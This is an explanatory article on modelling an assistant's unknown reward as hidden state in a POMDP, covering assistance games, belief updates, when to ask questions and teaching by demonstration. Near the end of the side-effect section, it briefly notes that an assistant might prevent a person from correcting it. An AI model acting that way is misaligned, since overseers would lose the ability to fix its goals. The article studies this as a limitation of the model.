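# Treating an unknown reward as hidden state in a partially observable decision process

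## What are a partially observable decision process and an assistance game?

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of planning for an agent that acts step by step in a world it can only partly see. A standard example is a robot with poor sensors that must find its way through an office building without knowing exactly where it is. An assistance game is a model of a person and a machine assistant who work towards the same reward, which only the person knows. Researchers have combined the two models by having the assistant treat the person's wishes much as the robot treats its position, as something it cannot see directly but can learn about from evidence.

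### Markov decision processes

The Markov decision process (MDP) is the simplest model in this family and has no hidden parts. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it by a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T and a reward function R. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, and R(s, a) is the reward the agent can expect from that step. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, so an agent that knows the current state gains nothing by remembering how it got there.

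Rewards arrive over many steps, and the usual way to add them up is to discount the later ones. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the agent maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

This sum equals the expected total reward in a process that stops after each step with probability 1 − γ. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and the value V(s) of a state under the best policy satisfies

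V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) ].

In words, the best return an agent can expect from s is the reward for this step plus the expected discounted value of the next state. An agent in an MDP may be very unsure what its actions will do, but it always knows which state it is in.

### Hidden state and belief

A POMDP removes that last piece of knowledge. It adds a set of possible observations and an observation function O, where O(s′, a, o) is the probability that the agent observes o after action a has brought the world to state s′. Since the agent no longer sees the state, it keeps a belief b, a probability distribution in which b(s) is the probability that the world is in state s. After taking action a and observing o, it computes a new belief b′ by Bayes' rule:

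b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b).

The sum gives the probability of each next state, based on the old belief and the transition probabilities. Multiplying by O then gives more weight to states that make the observation more likely, and dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a small puzzle. An agent stands before two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other, each arrangement equally likely. It can open a door, or it can listen, and listening points to the correct side 85% of the time. Listening leaves the tiger where it is, so the sum in the formula changes nothing and only the observation counts. Suppose the agent hears the tiger on the left. Its belief that the tiger is on the left becomes

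0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85.

A second reading from the left gives

0.85 × 0.85 / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) = 0.7225 / 0.745 ≈ 0.97.

Whether 0.85 is high enough to act on depends on the rewards. Finding the prize gives a reward of 10, meeting the tiger gives −100, and each act of listening gives −1. Opening the right-hand door immediately therefore has the following values.

| Readings so far | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the right-hand door |
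|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | −45 |
| Left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| Left, left | 0.97 | +6.7 |

With no readings, or with one, opening a door is worse than listening again, which has a reward of −1. In the full solution for an agent that plays indefinitely with discounting, the agent also listens until one side is two readings ahead, then opens the other door. Kaelbling and colleagues found that the required lead grows to five when the sensor is right only 65% of the time. Listening is worthwhile only because it improves the choice that follows, and the model has no special category for information-gathering actions.

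When actions can change the hidden state, the formula updates the belief for both the action and the observation in one calculation. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in a corridor of four cells. The third cell is the goal, and the robot is equally likely to be in any of the other three. It tries to move east, which works with probability 0.9 and otherwise sends it west, and then it does not see the goal. The probabilities for cells one, two and four change from a third each to 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45.

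The belief is also all that the agent needs to remember. In the tiger puzzle, each reading from the left multiplies the odds that the tiger is on the left by 17/3, and each reading from the right divides them by the same number. An agent that has heard left, right, left, left therefore has the same belief as one that has heard left twice, and it has no reason to act differently. This holds in general because future observations and rewards depend on the past only through the present state. The probability of each present state given the agent's history therefore contains all the information in that history that is useful for predicting them. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic.

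A POMDP is therefore an MDP whose states are beliefs. The agent always knows its own belief, so this MDP has no hidden state. The reward of an action is its average over the belief, Σₛ b(s) R(s, a), and the transitions come from the update formula. At a belief of 0.85, for example, listening leads to 0.97 with probability 0.745 and back to 0.50 with probability 0.255. The weighted average of these two beliefs is still 0.85, so the agent expects to learn something, but it cannot expect its probability that the tiger is on the left to rise on average. Exact planning takes a lot of computation because the beliefs form a continuum even when the world has two states.

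It seems odd for an agent to collect reward according to what it believes. Kaelbling and colleagues raise this worry and answer that the belief comes from a correct model of the world, so it matches the true frequencies and the reward computed from it is the true expected reward. This answer is sound, but it depends on the model being correct. Suppose the sensor is right 65% of the time, while the model assumes 85%. After two readings from the left, the agent has a belief of 0.97 and opens the right-hand door. The true probability is about 0.78, and the true expected reward of opening the door is close to −15.

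### Two decision-makers with different information

A POMDP has one decision-maker. When two decision-makers share a reward but receive different observations, the model is a decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP). Bernstein, Givan and colleagues define the two-agent version in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*. Each agent has its own actions and receives its own observations, and its policy takes only those observations as input. The next state and the single reward depend on both agents' actions. The POMDP and the MDP are special cases of the Dec-POMDP.

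The agents have no conflict of interest, so the difficulty comes only from what each of them knows. Suppose two people face the tiger's doors, each listens twice without hearing what the other hears, and they are paid only if they open the same safe door together. If one of them hears the tiger on the left both times, she is 97% sure where it is, but the probability that her partner also heard it on the left twice is only about 70%. A belief about the tiger is no longer a sufficient summary, because her best action now depends on what he is likely to do, which depends on what he heard and what he thinks she heard. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the extra difficulty to this need for beliefs about the other agent's beliefs. In the worst case, the general problem is far harder than a POMDP.

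### The assistance game

A person with an assistant is a pair of this kind. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of working out someone's reward function from their behaviour, and observe that it does not by itself yield a helpful machine. A robot that watches a person in the morning can learn that coffee is rewarding, but nobody wants the robot to start wanting coffee. It should want the person to have it. They therefore write the situation as a game in which both players receive the person's reward:

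M = ⟨ S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ ⟩.

H stands for the human, and the superscript R stands for the robot or assistant. A small example, in which the assistant has to choose between making coffee and making tea, shows what each part does.

- S is the set of world states, which both players see. Here it records whether a drink is ready, and which one.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the two sets of actions. The person can reach for the coffee jar or for the tea tin; the assistant can make coffee, make tea or wait.
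- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) gives the probability of the next state after both actions.
- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters. Here it has two members, "wants coffee" and "wants tea", and the actual one is θ.
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the shared reward. It pays 1 when the assistant makes the drink that the person wants and 0 otherwise.
- P₀(s₀, θ) is the probability distribution over the initial state and the reward parameter together. Here each drink has probability one half.
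- γ is the discount factor, as before.

Play begins with one draw of (s₀, θ) from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the person sees θ. At every step, both players see the current state, choose their actions, see each other's actions and receive the same reward, and the world state changes according to T. In the definition, the reward parameters θ are "static", meaning that they keep their value throughout the game, and they are written separately from the changing world state. The players' shared objective is to maximise the expected discounted sum of R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where the expectation is over both the draw of θ and the transitions.

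The set Θ can be as large as the application needs. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) suggest that for a coding assistant, θ could be the set of tests the finished program has to pass. In their experiments, an assistant helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft. There, θ is the complete plan of the house, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans.

In this definition, the assistant receives reward but does not observe it; its policy takes as input the history of states and actions, not past rewards. The transitions T also do not depend on θ. So once play has begun, the person's actions are the assistant's only evidence about what the person wants. A hand moving towards the coffee jar plays the same role as a sound from the left in the tiger puzzle. To interpret it, the assistant needs a probability of each human action for each θ, like the 85% in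 that puzzle.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) keeps the same tuple but lets the human move first in each step. It notes that because both players know the prior P₀, either can compute the assistant's belief about θ once the human's policy is given. The person therefore knows how the assistant will interpret a gesture before making it. This removes the regress of beliefs about beliefs that makes a general Dec-POMDP so hard. Only one player has private information, and it is a single value that never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the best pair of policies as the one the two players could agree on if they coordinated perfectly before the person saw θ, which is a demanding standard for a person and a newly bought machine.

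The shared reward reflects a strong claim by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that a machine's misalignment comes entirely from missing information. If designers could write down the right reward function, they could simply program it in. Economists study a similar relation between an employer and an employee, but the employee also has wishes of their own. In an assistance game, the assistant has no competing aim, and only its ignorance of θ keeps it from serving perfectly.

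POMDPs, the older part of this framework, come from operations research. The earliest works on them that *Point-based approximations for fast POMDP solving* cites are by Åström in 1965 and Sondik in 1971. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) applied the idea to helping people in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. In their "hidden-goal MDP", a user picks a goal at the start of an episode, such as a folder to open on a computer, and the assistant sees the user's actions but not the goal. The user's behaviour is a fixed part of the model, like the sensor in the tiger puzzle. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the human a second decision-maker, who may choose actions to inform the assistant, and named the result cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). "Assistance game" has since become the common name, and Laidlaw and colleagues use it for both lines of work. They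 use "assistance POMDP" for the single-agent problem the assistant faces once the human's policy is fixed.

In all of these models, θ is like the tiger's location or the robot's position: it has a definite value, but it is hidden. The comparison is useful but not exact. A designer can measure a sensor's accuracy by opening the doors and counting how often the sensor was right. Hadfield-Menell separates the environment from the goal because one can learn how the environment works with enough data, but no amount of data identifies the goal without a further assumption about how goals produce behaviour. What does an assistant gain when its designers treat θ as part of the hidden state, and what must they assume about the person to do so?

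## How does an unknown reward become part of the hidden state?

An assistance game has two decision-makers, but a POMDP has only one. To turn the game into a POMDP, designers specify the person's behaviour in advance with a human model, which gives the probability π_H(aᴴ | s, θ) that the person takes action aᴴ for every world state s and reward parameter θ. Mathematically, the person is then part of the assistant's environment and no longer a decision-maker. Laidlaw and colleagues credit Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, with showing that finding the assistant's best response to a fixed human policy is equivalent to solving a single-agent POMDP, called the assistance POMDP.

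### Building the assistance POMDP

Each part of the POMDP comes from a part of the game.

- The state is the pair (s, θ). The assistant sees s and does not see θ.
- The actions are the assistant's own, Aᴿ.
- The transition changes s and leaves θ alone. After action aᴿ, the probability of moving from (s, θ) to (s′, θ) is Σ π_H(aᴴ | s, θ) T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), where the sum runs over the person's possible actions. The probability of moving to a pair with a different θ is 0.
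- The observation is the new world state together with the action the person has just taken.
- The reward is Σ π_H(aᴴ | s, θ) R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), again summed over the person's actions, with θ read from the state.

The initial belief comes from P₀, and the discount factor stays the same. The sums remove the second player by treating aᴴ, which the person chose in the game, as a random event whose probability depends on the hidden part of the POMDP's state.

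In the standard definition, the probability of an observation depends on the assistant's action and the new state, but the new world state s′ may not include the person's latest action. The designer can fix this by adding that action to the state as a visible part.

### Where the evidence comes from

The usual belief update now applies. Suppose the assistant has belief b(θ), takes action aᴿ in state s, sees the person take action aᴴ, and then sees the new state s′. The joint probability of a particular θ and these observations is

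b(θ) · π_H(aᴴ | s, θ) · T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ).

The last factor is the same for every θ, so it cancels when the assistant makes the probabilities add up to 1. What remains is

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · π_H(aᴴ | s, θ).

The formula shows why the person's actions are the only evidence about θ. The assistant learns something about the kitchen when the kettle fails, but it learns nothing about what the person wants. Its own action carries no evidence either, because it chose that action without seeing θ. If two values of θ lead the person to behave identically in every state, the assistant cannot tell them apart however long it watches.

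The cancellation requires the transitions to be independent of θ. Fern and colleagues let them depend on the user's goal, because it can be convenient to model a message from the user as a change in the world. A change of state can then be evidence too, although the information still comes from what the user communicated.

The coffee-and-tea example shows the update at work, with more detailed rewards than before. Coffee is worth 10 to a coffee-lover and tea is worth 6 to a tea-lover. The wrong drink is worth 0 to either, and the two types are equally likely. For the human model, suppose the person reaches for a container with probability proportional to exp(0.2 × value), where the value is that of the drink inside. This is a Boltzmann model, in which better actions are more likely but mistakes happen. A coffee-lover then reaches for the coffee jar with probability 0.88, and a tea-lover does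 so with probability 0.23. If the assistant sees a hand move towards the jar, its belief that the person wants coffee rises from 0.50 to

0.88 / (0.88 + 0.23) ≈ 0.79.

A second reach for the jar raises it to about 0.94. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that many algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning amount to this kind of state estimation. The algorithms differ in the human policy they assume. Some assume an expert who always acts optimally, and others assume a noisy expert, as this example does.

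The second reach counts as fresh evidence only because, in the model, the person has no memory and her action depends on just the current state and θ. If she instead tends to repeat her last action, she will probably reach for the jar again whichever drink she wants, and an assistant that gives the second reach the same weight as the first will become too confident. The fix is to add what she remembers, m, to the state, making it (s, m, θ), and to use π_H(aᴴ | s, m, θ) in the update. The assistant can track m exactly if it consists of events that both players saw. If m is private, such as her mood, it is another hidden variable, and the assistant needs a joint belief about m and θ.

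Fern and colleagues treat the memoryless user as a simplification that designers can drop, for instance to model a user who divides a goal into subgoals. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a model with access to the history predicted people's actions in Minecraft better than a memoryless one. They note that such a model can also represent a mixture of people with different skill levels. In the terms used here, a player's skill is another hidden constant beside θ, and the history helps because it contains evidence about both.

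P₀ is a joint distribution over the initial state and θ, so the initial state can give the robot information about θ. For example, a robot that sees a worn coffee grinder next to an unopened box of tea can infer that the kitchen's owner probably prefers coffee. In *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Shah develops this idea for a robot that enters an environment where people have already been acting, and infers their reward from the state their behaviour has produced. A robot that optimised this inferred reward would tend to leave everything as it is, because the inference assumes that people have already arranged things to suit themselves. Shah therefore proposes using the result as a prior, which the robot updates as it interacts with the person.

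### Deciding whether to ask

Suppose the assistant can ask the person which drink she wants, with a reward of −1 for interrupting her. Asking changes the visible state from "no question pending" to "question pending", and the human model gives the probability of each answer in that state for each θ. There are only a few steps, so the discount factor can be 1.

| Plan | Return if she wants coffee | Return if she wants tea | Expected return |
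|---|---|---|---|
| Make coffee at once | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Make tea at once | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Ask first, answers always correct | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Ask first, answers correct 90% of the time | 8 | 4.4 | 6.2 |

We get the 6.2 by working backwards from the answers. After the answer "coffee", the belief in coffee is 0.9, and making coffee is worth 9. After the answer "tea", the belief in tea is 0.9, and making tea is worth 5.4. The two answers are equally likely beforehand, so the average is 7.2, and subtracting 1 for asking the question leaves 6.2.

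Like listening in the tiger puzzle, asking helps only by improving the choice that follows, so the reward function needs no bonus for asking. When the answer cannot change that choice, the question is worth nothing. If answers were right only 60% of the time, an assistant that heard "tea" would still have a belief of 0.4 in coffee. The expected reward would then be 4 for coffee and 3.6 for tea, so the assistant would make coffee whatever the answer. With these rewards and even odds, asking is worthwhile only if the answers are right more than 75% of the time.

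The same reasoning determines when to stop gathering evidence. Let b be the probability the assistant assigns to the person wanting coffee, and suppose the person's answers are fully reliable. Making coffee is worth 10b, making tea is worth 6(1 − b), and asking is worth 10b + 6(1 − b) − 1. Asking is best when b is between 0.10 and about 0.83, because the expected loss from the better guess is then greater than the penalty of 1 for asking. The range extends further towards tea because making tea for someone who wants coffee loses a reward of 10, compared with 6 for the opposite mistake. The assistant should still ask after seeing one reach for the coffee jar, which raises b to 0.79, but should make coffee after seeing two.

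Adding a bonus for each question to encourage curiosity would make the assistant worse at its job. At a belief of 0.95, serving coffee right away is worth 9.5 to the person and asking first is worth 8.8. A bonus of 2 would make the assistant ask anyway, and the person would lose 0.7 on average.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) contrasts assistance games with earlier algorithms that made teaching an explicit objective. It cites an experiment by Woodward and colleagues in which neural networks trained on an assistance game learned to seek information and answer questions without a separate incentive to do so. The human side could also adapt in that experiment, which allows for people who act in order to teach. The assistance POMDP includes such people only if the designer has written teaching into the human model. The assistant's incentive to ask questions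 does not depend on them, since it arises even when the person's behaviour is fixed.

### When no more evidence can come

At some point the assistant may have to act without any prospect of learning more. Perhaps the person has gone out, or the designers have ended the training period. The belief b then stays the same whatever happens, and neither the assistant's actions nor the course of the world depends on θ any longer. The expected return of a policy is

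Σ_θ b(θ) · E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ; θ) ] = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R̄(sₜ, aₜ) ], where R̄(s, a) = Σ_θ b(θ) R(s, a; θ).

The equality holds because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. The problem is now an ordinary MDP with the mean reward function R̄, and the assistant's best policy is the one that maximises R̄.

With even odds, coffee has a mean reward of 5 and tea has a mean reward of 3, so the assistant makes coffee. The best action can also be one that the assistant would never choose if it knew θ. If the kitchen also has cocoa, which is worth 5.5 to both types, an assistant that cannot find out θ should make cocoa, even though each type prefers another drink.

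Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state the result in a slightly different form, for a game in which the person first demonstrates and the robot then acts alone. Their theorem is that in the second phase the robot should maximise the reward for the mean θ. In their example, a paperclip is worth θ, which lies between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person can make two items in total, while the robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If the person makes two staples whenever θ is below one third, then after seeing her do so the robot's belief is uniform between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. Ninety staples are then worth 75, fifty of each are worth 50 and ninety paperclips are worth 15, so the robot makes staples.

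Averaging θ works here because the reward is linear in θ. When the reward is not linear, averaging θ can give a different result from averaging the reward. Suppose a person wants either no sugar or four spoonfuls, with equal probability, and θ is the number she wants. The right amount gives a reward of 10 and any other amount gives 0. The mean θ is 2, so an assistant that optimised for it would add two spoonfuls and get a reward of 0 in either case. Averaging the reward instead gives 5 for no sugar or four spoonfuls, and 0 for two.

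The discrepancy depends partly on how the designer encodes θ. With finitely many possible rewards, θ can be a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the true reward. The reward is then linear in θ, and the mean of θ is the belief. In the sugar example, this mean is (½, ½), which gives each of the two possibilities probability ½. Encoding θ as a single number instead gives a mean of 2, which matches neither possibility.

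### Learning the reward first

An alternative is to divide the work between two modules, one that interacts with the person to estimate her reward and another that acts on the estimate. On the podcast TalkRL, Rohin Shah describes the argument of *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* as a comparison between this arrangement, which he calls reward learning, and assistance, in which one planner does both jobs. The comparison concerns what a system does once it is running, not how it is trained. Shah says that designers could use human feedback to train either kind of system.

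His main example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice while she is at the office. The robot does not know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, and it cannot reach her. The crust is the same for all three, so an assistant can plan to make the crust, wait for Alice, ask which filling she wants and then finish the pie. A system that must finish learning before it acts cannot form this plan, because its second module has no action for asking a question.

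In the drinks example, both coffee and tea need hot water. Suppose the person is out, and waiting for the kettle after she returns reduces the reward by 2. An assistant that boils the water before she returns and then asks what she wants earns 7. A system that waits for her answer before doing anything loses those 2 and earns 5, no more than it would earn by having coffee ready without asking.

Separating reward learning from planning also affects which questions a system asks. Shah imagines a household robot that tries to learn its owner's whole reward function. It first asks when she likes to eat dinner, then what colour she would paint the house, and eventually where she would want to hide if Martians invaded. The answers are all facts about her reward, but the last is not worth interrupting her for. To recognise this, the robot needs to predict which decisions it will face, and those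 predictions are made in the planning module. A single planner that handles both learning and acting can postpone the question until an invasion looks likely.

A planner that learns as it acts can also learn from behaviour that the person didn't intend as an answer. In another of Shah's examples, a robot loading the dishwasher sees a person collecting ingredients for a pie and fetches a mixing bowl. A reward learner could instead watch the person make one pie from start to finish and help with the next. Laidlaw and colleagues observed similar behaviour in Minecraft. Their assistant could begin by digging a foundation, which requires little knowledge of the house. After it built the walls too high, the person broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant removed the others.

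These structural arguments show that one planner can do things that two separated modules cannot, but not that the difference is always large. If the person is available at the start, questions take little time or effort, and the later decisions are predictable, the separated system may lose very little. Shah's paper shows that reward learning is equivalent to an assistance problem with two phases, in which all communication takes place in the first. The second module then receives a belief that will never change, so the best it can do is maximise the mean reward function. It cannot plan around evidence that has yet to arrive.

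### The same construction in other problems

The hidden-goal MDP of Fern and colleagues is a POMDP of this kind, and it does not require the user to act optimally. If the assistant knew the user's goal, it would face an ordinary MDP in which each transition combines its own action with the user's response. Each goal defines one such MDP, and all of them have the same states. One is drawn at random at the start of each episode, and the assistant does not observe which. The combined problem has the state space S × G, where G is the set of goals and the goal stays fixed during an episode. This is the assistance POMDP for a turn-taking game, with G in place of Θ.

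If G is a set of dishes, the user's choice of ingredients changes the assistant's belief about which dish they are making. Unlike a system that only predicts goals, the assistant can then weigh fetching a pan that several dishes need against waiting for clearer evidence, without the designer writing a rule for each situation. The method requires the user's policy and the probabilities of the goals. Fern and colleagues estimate both from experience, since an assistant usually meets a new user without knowing either.

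Shared control of a robot arm, which Javdani and colleagues studied, has the same form. A person steers the arm with a joystick towards one of several objects, and the robot adds movements of its own. The state s is the position of the arm and the objects, θ is the object the person wants, and aᴴ is the movement of the joystick. A push to the left is more probable if the person wants an object on the left, so it raises the probability of the objects on that side. If two cups stand side by side across the table, the robot can move the arm towards both well before the belief settles on one of them. A system that waited until the goal was certain would give no help for most of the movement.

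In these problems the evidence arrives gradually. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) study a case where it arrives all at once, which they call a delayed-specification game. The person does nothing informative until a random time t, when she reveals the whole reward function. Because t does not depend on θ or on anything the assistant does, her silence is equally probable under every θ, and the assistant's belief stays at the prior until then. At t the assistant becomes certain of the reward, and from then on it follows the best policy for it.

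The interesting question is what it should do before then. Turner and colleagues prove that its expected return, scaled by 1 − γ, is

(1 − γ) · E[ Σᵢ₌₀ᵗ γⁱ R̄(sᵢ) ] + E[ γᵗ⁺¹ · POWER(sₜ) ].

The left-hand term is the mean reward the assistant collects before it learns which reward is correct. POWER(s) measures how well an agent could do from state s if it knew the correct reward, averaged over all the possible rewards. The assistant therefore balances acting on its best guess against keeping its options open. Turner and colleagues compare the assistant to a taxi driver without a fare, who waits where passengers with many different destinations are likely to appear, and to a restaurant that prepares for a range of possible orders.

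The drinks example illustrates this balance. Suppose the assistant has hot water for one cup. If it pours the water onto the coffee now, the expected return is 5. If it waits, each step reduces the return by 1, and on each step the person announces her choice with probability p. The expected wait is 1/p steps and the right drink gives a return of 8 on average, so the expected return from waiting is 8 − 1/p. Waiting is therefore better when p is greater than one third. For smaller p, the assistant should make the coffee, just as it would if no evidence were coming and it maximised the mean reward function. Turner and colleagues find more generally that, as the expected time of the announcement moves further into the future, the assistant can do no better than maximise R̄.

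Turner and colleagues developed the model to explain how an agent can avoid harmful side effects. An agent that breaks the furniture while crossing a room may lose little under its current reward, but it loses the ability to do well under many rewards that its designer might specify later. They acknowledge that the protection is limited. In the model, the person announces the reward at a time that the assistant cannot affect. In a real environment that they share, the assistant may be able to prevent her from correcting it, and the power to pursue many goals can include the power to prevent that correction.

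## What if the human acts in order to teach?

The assistance POMDP depends on a human model that designers fix before the assistant starts to plan. But a person who knows that the assistant is learning from her may act differently, and the assistant should then interpret the same action differently. Hadfield-Menell calls the fixed model useful but "wrong in potentially meaningful ways", because the person's policy can depend on the assistant's.

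The drinks example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the assistant cannot ask questions. Before it makes a drink, the person can fill the kettle, which is worth 1 to her whichever drink she wants, or stand still, which is worth 0. A person who gives no thought to the assistant's learning always fills the kettle. The assistant learns nothing from this and makes coffee, which is the better guess, so the average return is 1 + 5 = 6.

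Now suppose the two have agreed that she will fill the kettle if she wants coffee and stand still if she wants tea. The assistant can then infer θ from her action, which it couldn't do when she filled the kettle regardless of her preference, so it always makes the right drink. A coffee-lover gets 11 and a tea-lover gets 6, for an average of 8.5. The tea-lover gives up 1 by leaving the kettle alone and gains 6 by getting tea.

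*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) computes the best joint behaviour for a cooking task and finds a signal of this kind. The person wants either a sandwich (one meat, two bread) or a soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes), and the robot begins by preparing meat. A person who ignored the robot's uncertainty might start with bread in either case. In the best joint solution, she prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing wastes a turn, but preparing bread would leave the robot unsure which meal she wants. This solution always produced the right meal. When the person acted in isolation and the robot assumed she would, the pair failed up to half the time.

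### A coordinator for both players

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that finding the best pair of policies also reduces to a single-agent POMDP, even though neither policy is fixed in advance. They used a construction that Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis developed for teams with partly shared information in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012). The construction introduces a coordinator, which *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (Khan and Subramanian, 2023) describes as a fictitious entity. The coordinator knows only the information that all the players share, and it gives each player a rule for turning private information into an action.

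In an assistance game, the assistant has no private information, so its rule is simply an action. The person's private information is θ, so her rule is a function δ that assigns a human action to every possible θ. The coordinator POMDP has these parts:

- The state is the pair (s, θ), as in the assistance POMDP.
- The action is the pair (δ, aᴿ).
- The world moves from s to s′ with probability T(s′ | s, δ(θ), aᴿ), and θ stays the same.
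- The observation is the new world state together with the person's action, δ(θ).
- The reward is R(s, δ(θ), aᴿ; θ).

The coordinator chooses a rule δ that assigns an action to every possible θ. The person looks up her own θ in the rule, and her action gives the coordinator information about θ, which it never observes directly. When she takes action aᴴ, the coordinator rules out every θ for which δ(θ) is a different action and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The designer no longer has to supply the likelihoods in a human model, because the rule determines them.

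The kettle example has two human actions and two values of θ, so there are four possible rules for the person's move. If the assistant waits during that move and then makes the best drink it can, the returns are as follows.

| Rule for the person | Return if she wants coffee | Return if she wants tea | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fill the kettle | 11 | 1 | 6 |
| Always stand still | 10 | 0 | 5 |
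| Fill for coffee, stand still for tea | 11 | 6 | 8.5 |
| Stand still for coffee, fill for tea | 10 | 7 | 8.5 |

The coordinator compares these averages as it would compare any other actions, so teaching, like asking, needs no bonus of its own.

Theorem 1 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues states that every assistance game has a POMDP of this kind with |S| · |Θ| hidden states, and that for any pair of policies in the game, some policy in the POMDP achieves the same return. The small number of hidden states is the important part, and it is possible because the only private information in the game is θ, which the person receives once at the start. In a general Dec-POMDP, each player's next action can depend on all of that player's private observations, so the coordinator's hidden state must include those histories, and the number of possible histories grows with every step.

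There is therefore an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant uses only the current state and its belief about θ, and the person uses only these and her own θ.

The drawback is that the coordinator must choose from a very large set of actions. Malik and colleagues give the number of choices at each step as |Aᴴ|^|Θ| · |Aᴿ|, because the coordinator must pick a human action separately for every θ. With 5 human actions, 5 assistant actions and 10 values of θ, there are 5¹⁰ rules assigning the person an action for each θ, and 5¹¹ joint choices, or about 49 million. Each additional value of θ multiplies the total by five. Later algorithms avoid listing all these rules, but the theorem alone does not make large assistance games easy to solve.

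### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a good demonstration can differ from expert performance, using their game in which paperclips are worth θ each and staples are worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. At the start, θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

A greedy demonstrator maximises the value of her own two items. Two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), one of each is worth 1, and two paperclips are worth 2θ. She therefore makes staples when θ is below 0.5 and paperclips when it is above 0.5. She might make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

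Suppose the robot expects this behaviour. If it sees two staples, its belief about θ becomes uniform between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. Ninety staples are then worth 67.5 and 50 of each item are worth 50, so it makes 90 staples. By symmetry, it makes 90 paperclips after seeing two paperclips. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5. Ninety of either item are then worth 45 and 50 of each are worth 50, so it makes 50 of each.

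The person can work out these responses and add the robot's output to her own.

| The person makes | The robot then makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| One of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| Two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

Making two staples gives the same total as making one of each when 92(1 − θ) = 51, so θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. Making two paperclips gives the same total as making one of each when 92θ = 51, so θ = 51/92, or about 0.554. Between these two values she should make one of each. At θ = 0.49, making one of each instead of two staples reduces the value of her own items from 1.02 to 1 but raises the value of the robot's from 45.9 to 50.

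The robot has no reason to change its responses once she behaves this way. After two staples, its belief is uniform between 0 and 41/92, and staples are still best. After one of each, its belief is uniform between 41/92 and 51/92, with a mean of 0.5, and fifty of each is still best. Each policy is therefore a best response to the other. The greedy policy is not a best response, because when the robot expects greedy demonstrations, a person does better by giving a different kind.

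Teaching raises the total reward in this game only slightly, from 69 to about 69.27 averaged over all values of θ, because it changes the human's demonstration only for a narrow range of θ. The robot does not need to understand that she is teaching. If it takes a demonstration of one of each item to mean that θ is exactly 0.5, it is wrong about θ but still makes the right items.

### An early experiment

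The same paper tests the idea on a larger problem, in which a robot navigates a grid where some areas are more rewarding than others. A simulated person steers the robot for the first half of the time, and the robot then acts alone. The reward is a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features of each location, and θ is the list of weights. The robot estimates θ with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method that assumes a noisy expert.

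The simulated person either demonstrates as an expert or chooses a path τ that maximises

φ(τ) · θ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

Here φ(τ) is the total of each feature along the path, φ_θ is the total the robot would expect on average from someone with reward parameter θ, and η determines how much the person values communication. The left-hand term is the reward for the demonstration itself, and the other term penalises paths that would mislead the robot. In the paper's illustration, the expert goes straight to the most rewarding spot and stays there, so the robot learns little except where the maximum is. The teaching path visits both rewarding areas.

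Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested both kinds of demonstration on 500 randomly drawn reward parameters. Regret is the reward the robot loses because it does not know θ.

| Number of features | Demonstration | Regret | Squared error in θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Expert | 11.3 | 9.7 |
| 3 | Teaching | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | Expert | 16.1 | 15.3 |
| 10 | Teaching | 4.3 | 13.3 |

With 10 features, teaching hardly improved the estimate of θ, but it cut regret by almost three quarters. The robot still had many of the weights wrong, but those errors mattered much less for choosing where to go. The paper describes the benefit as especially large with 10 features, although regret fell by 11.8 in that case and by 11.1 with 3 features.

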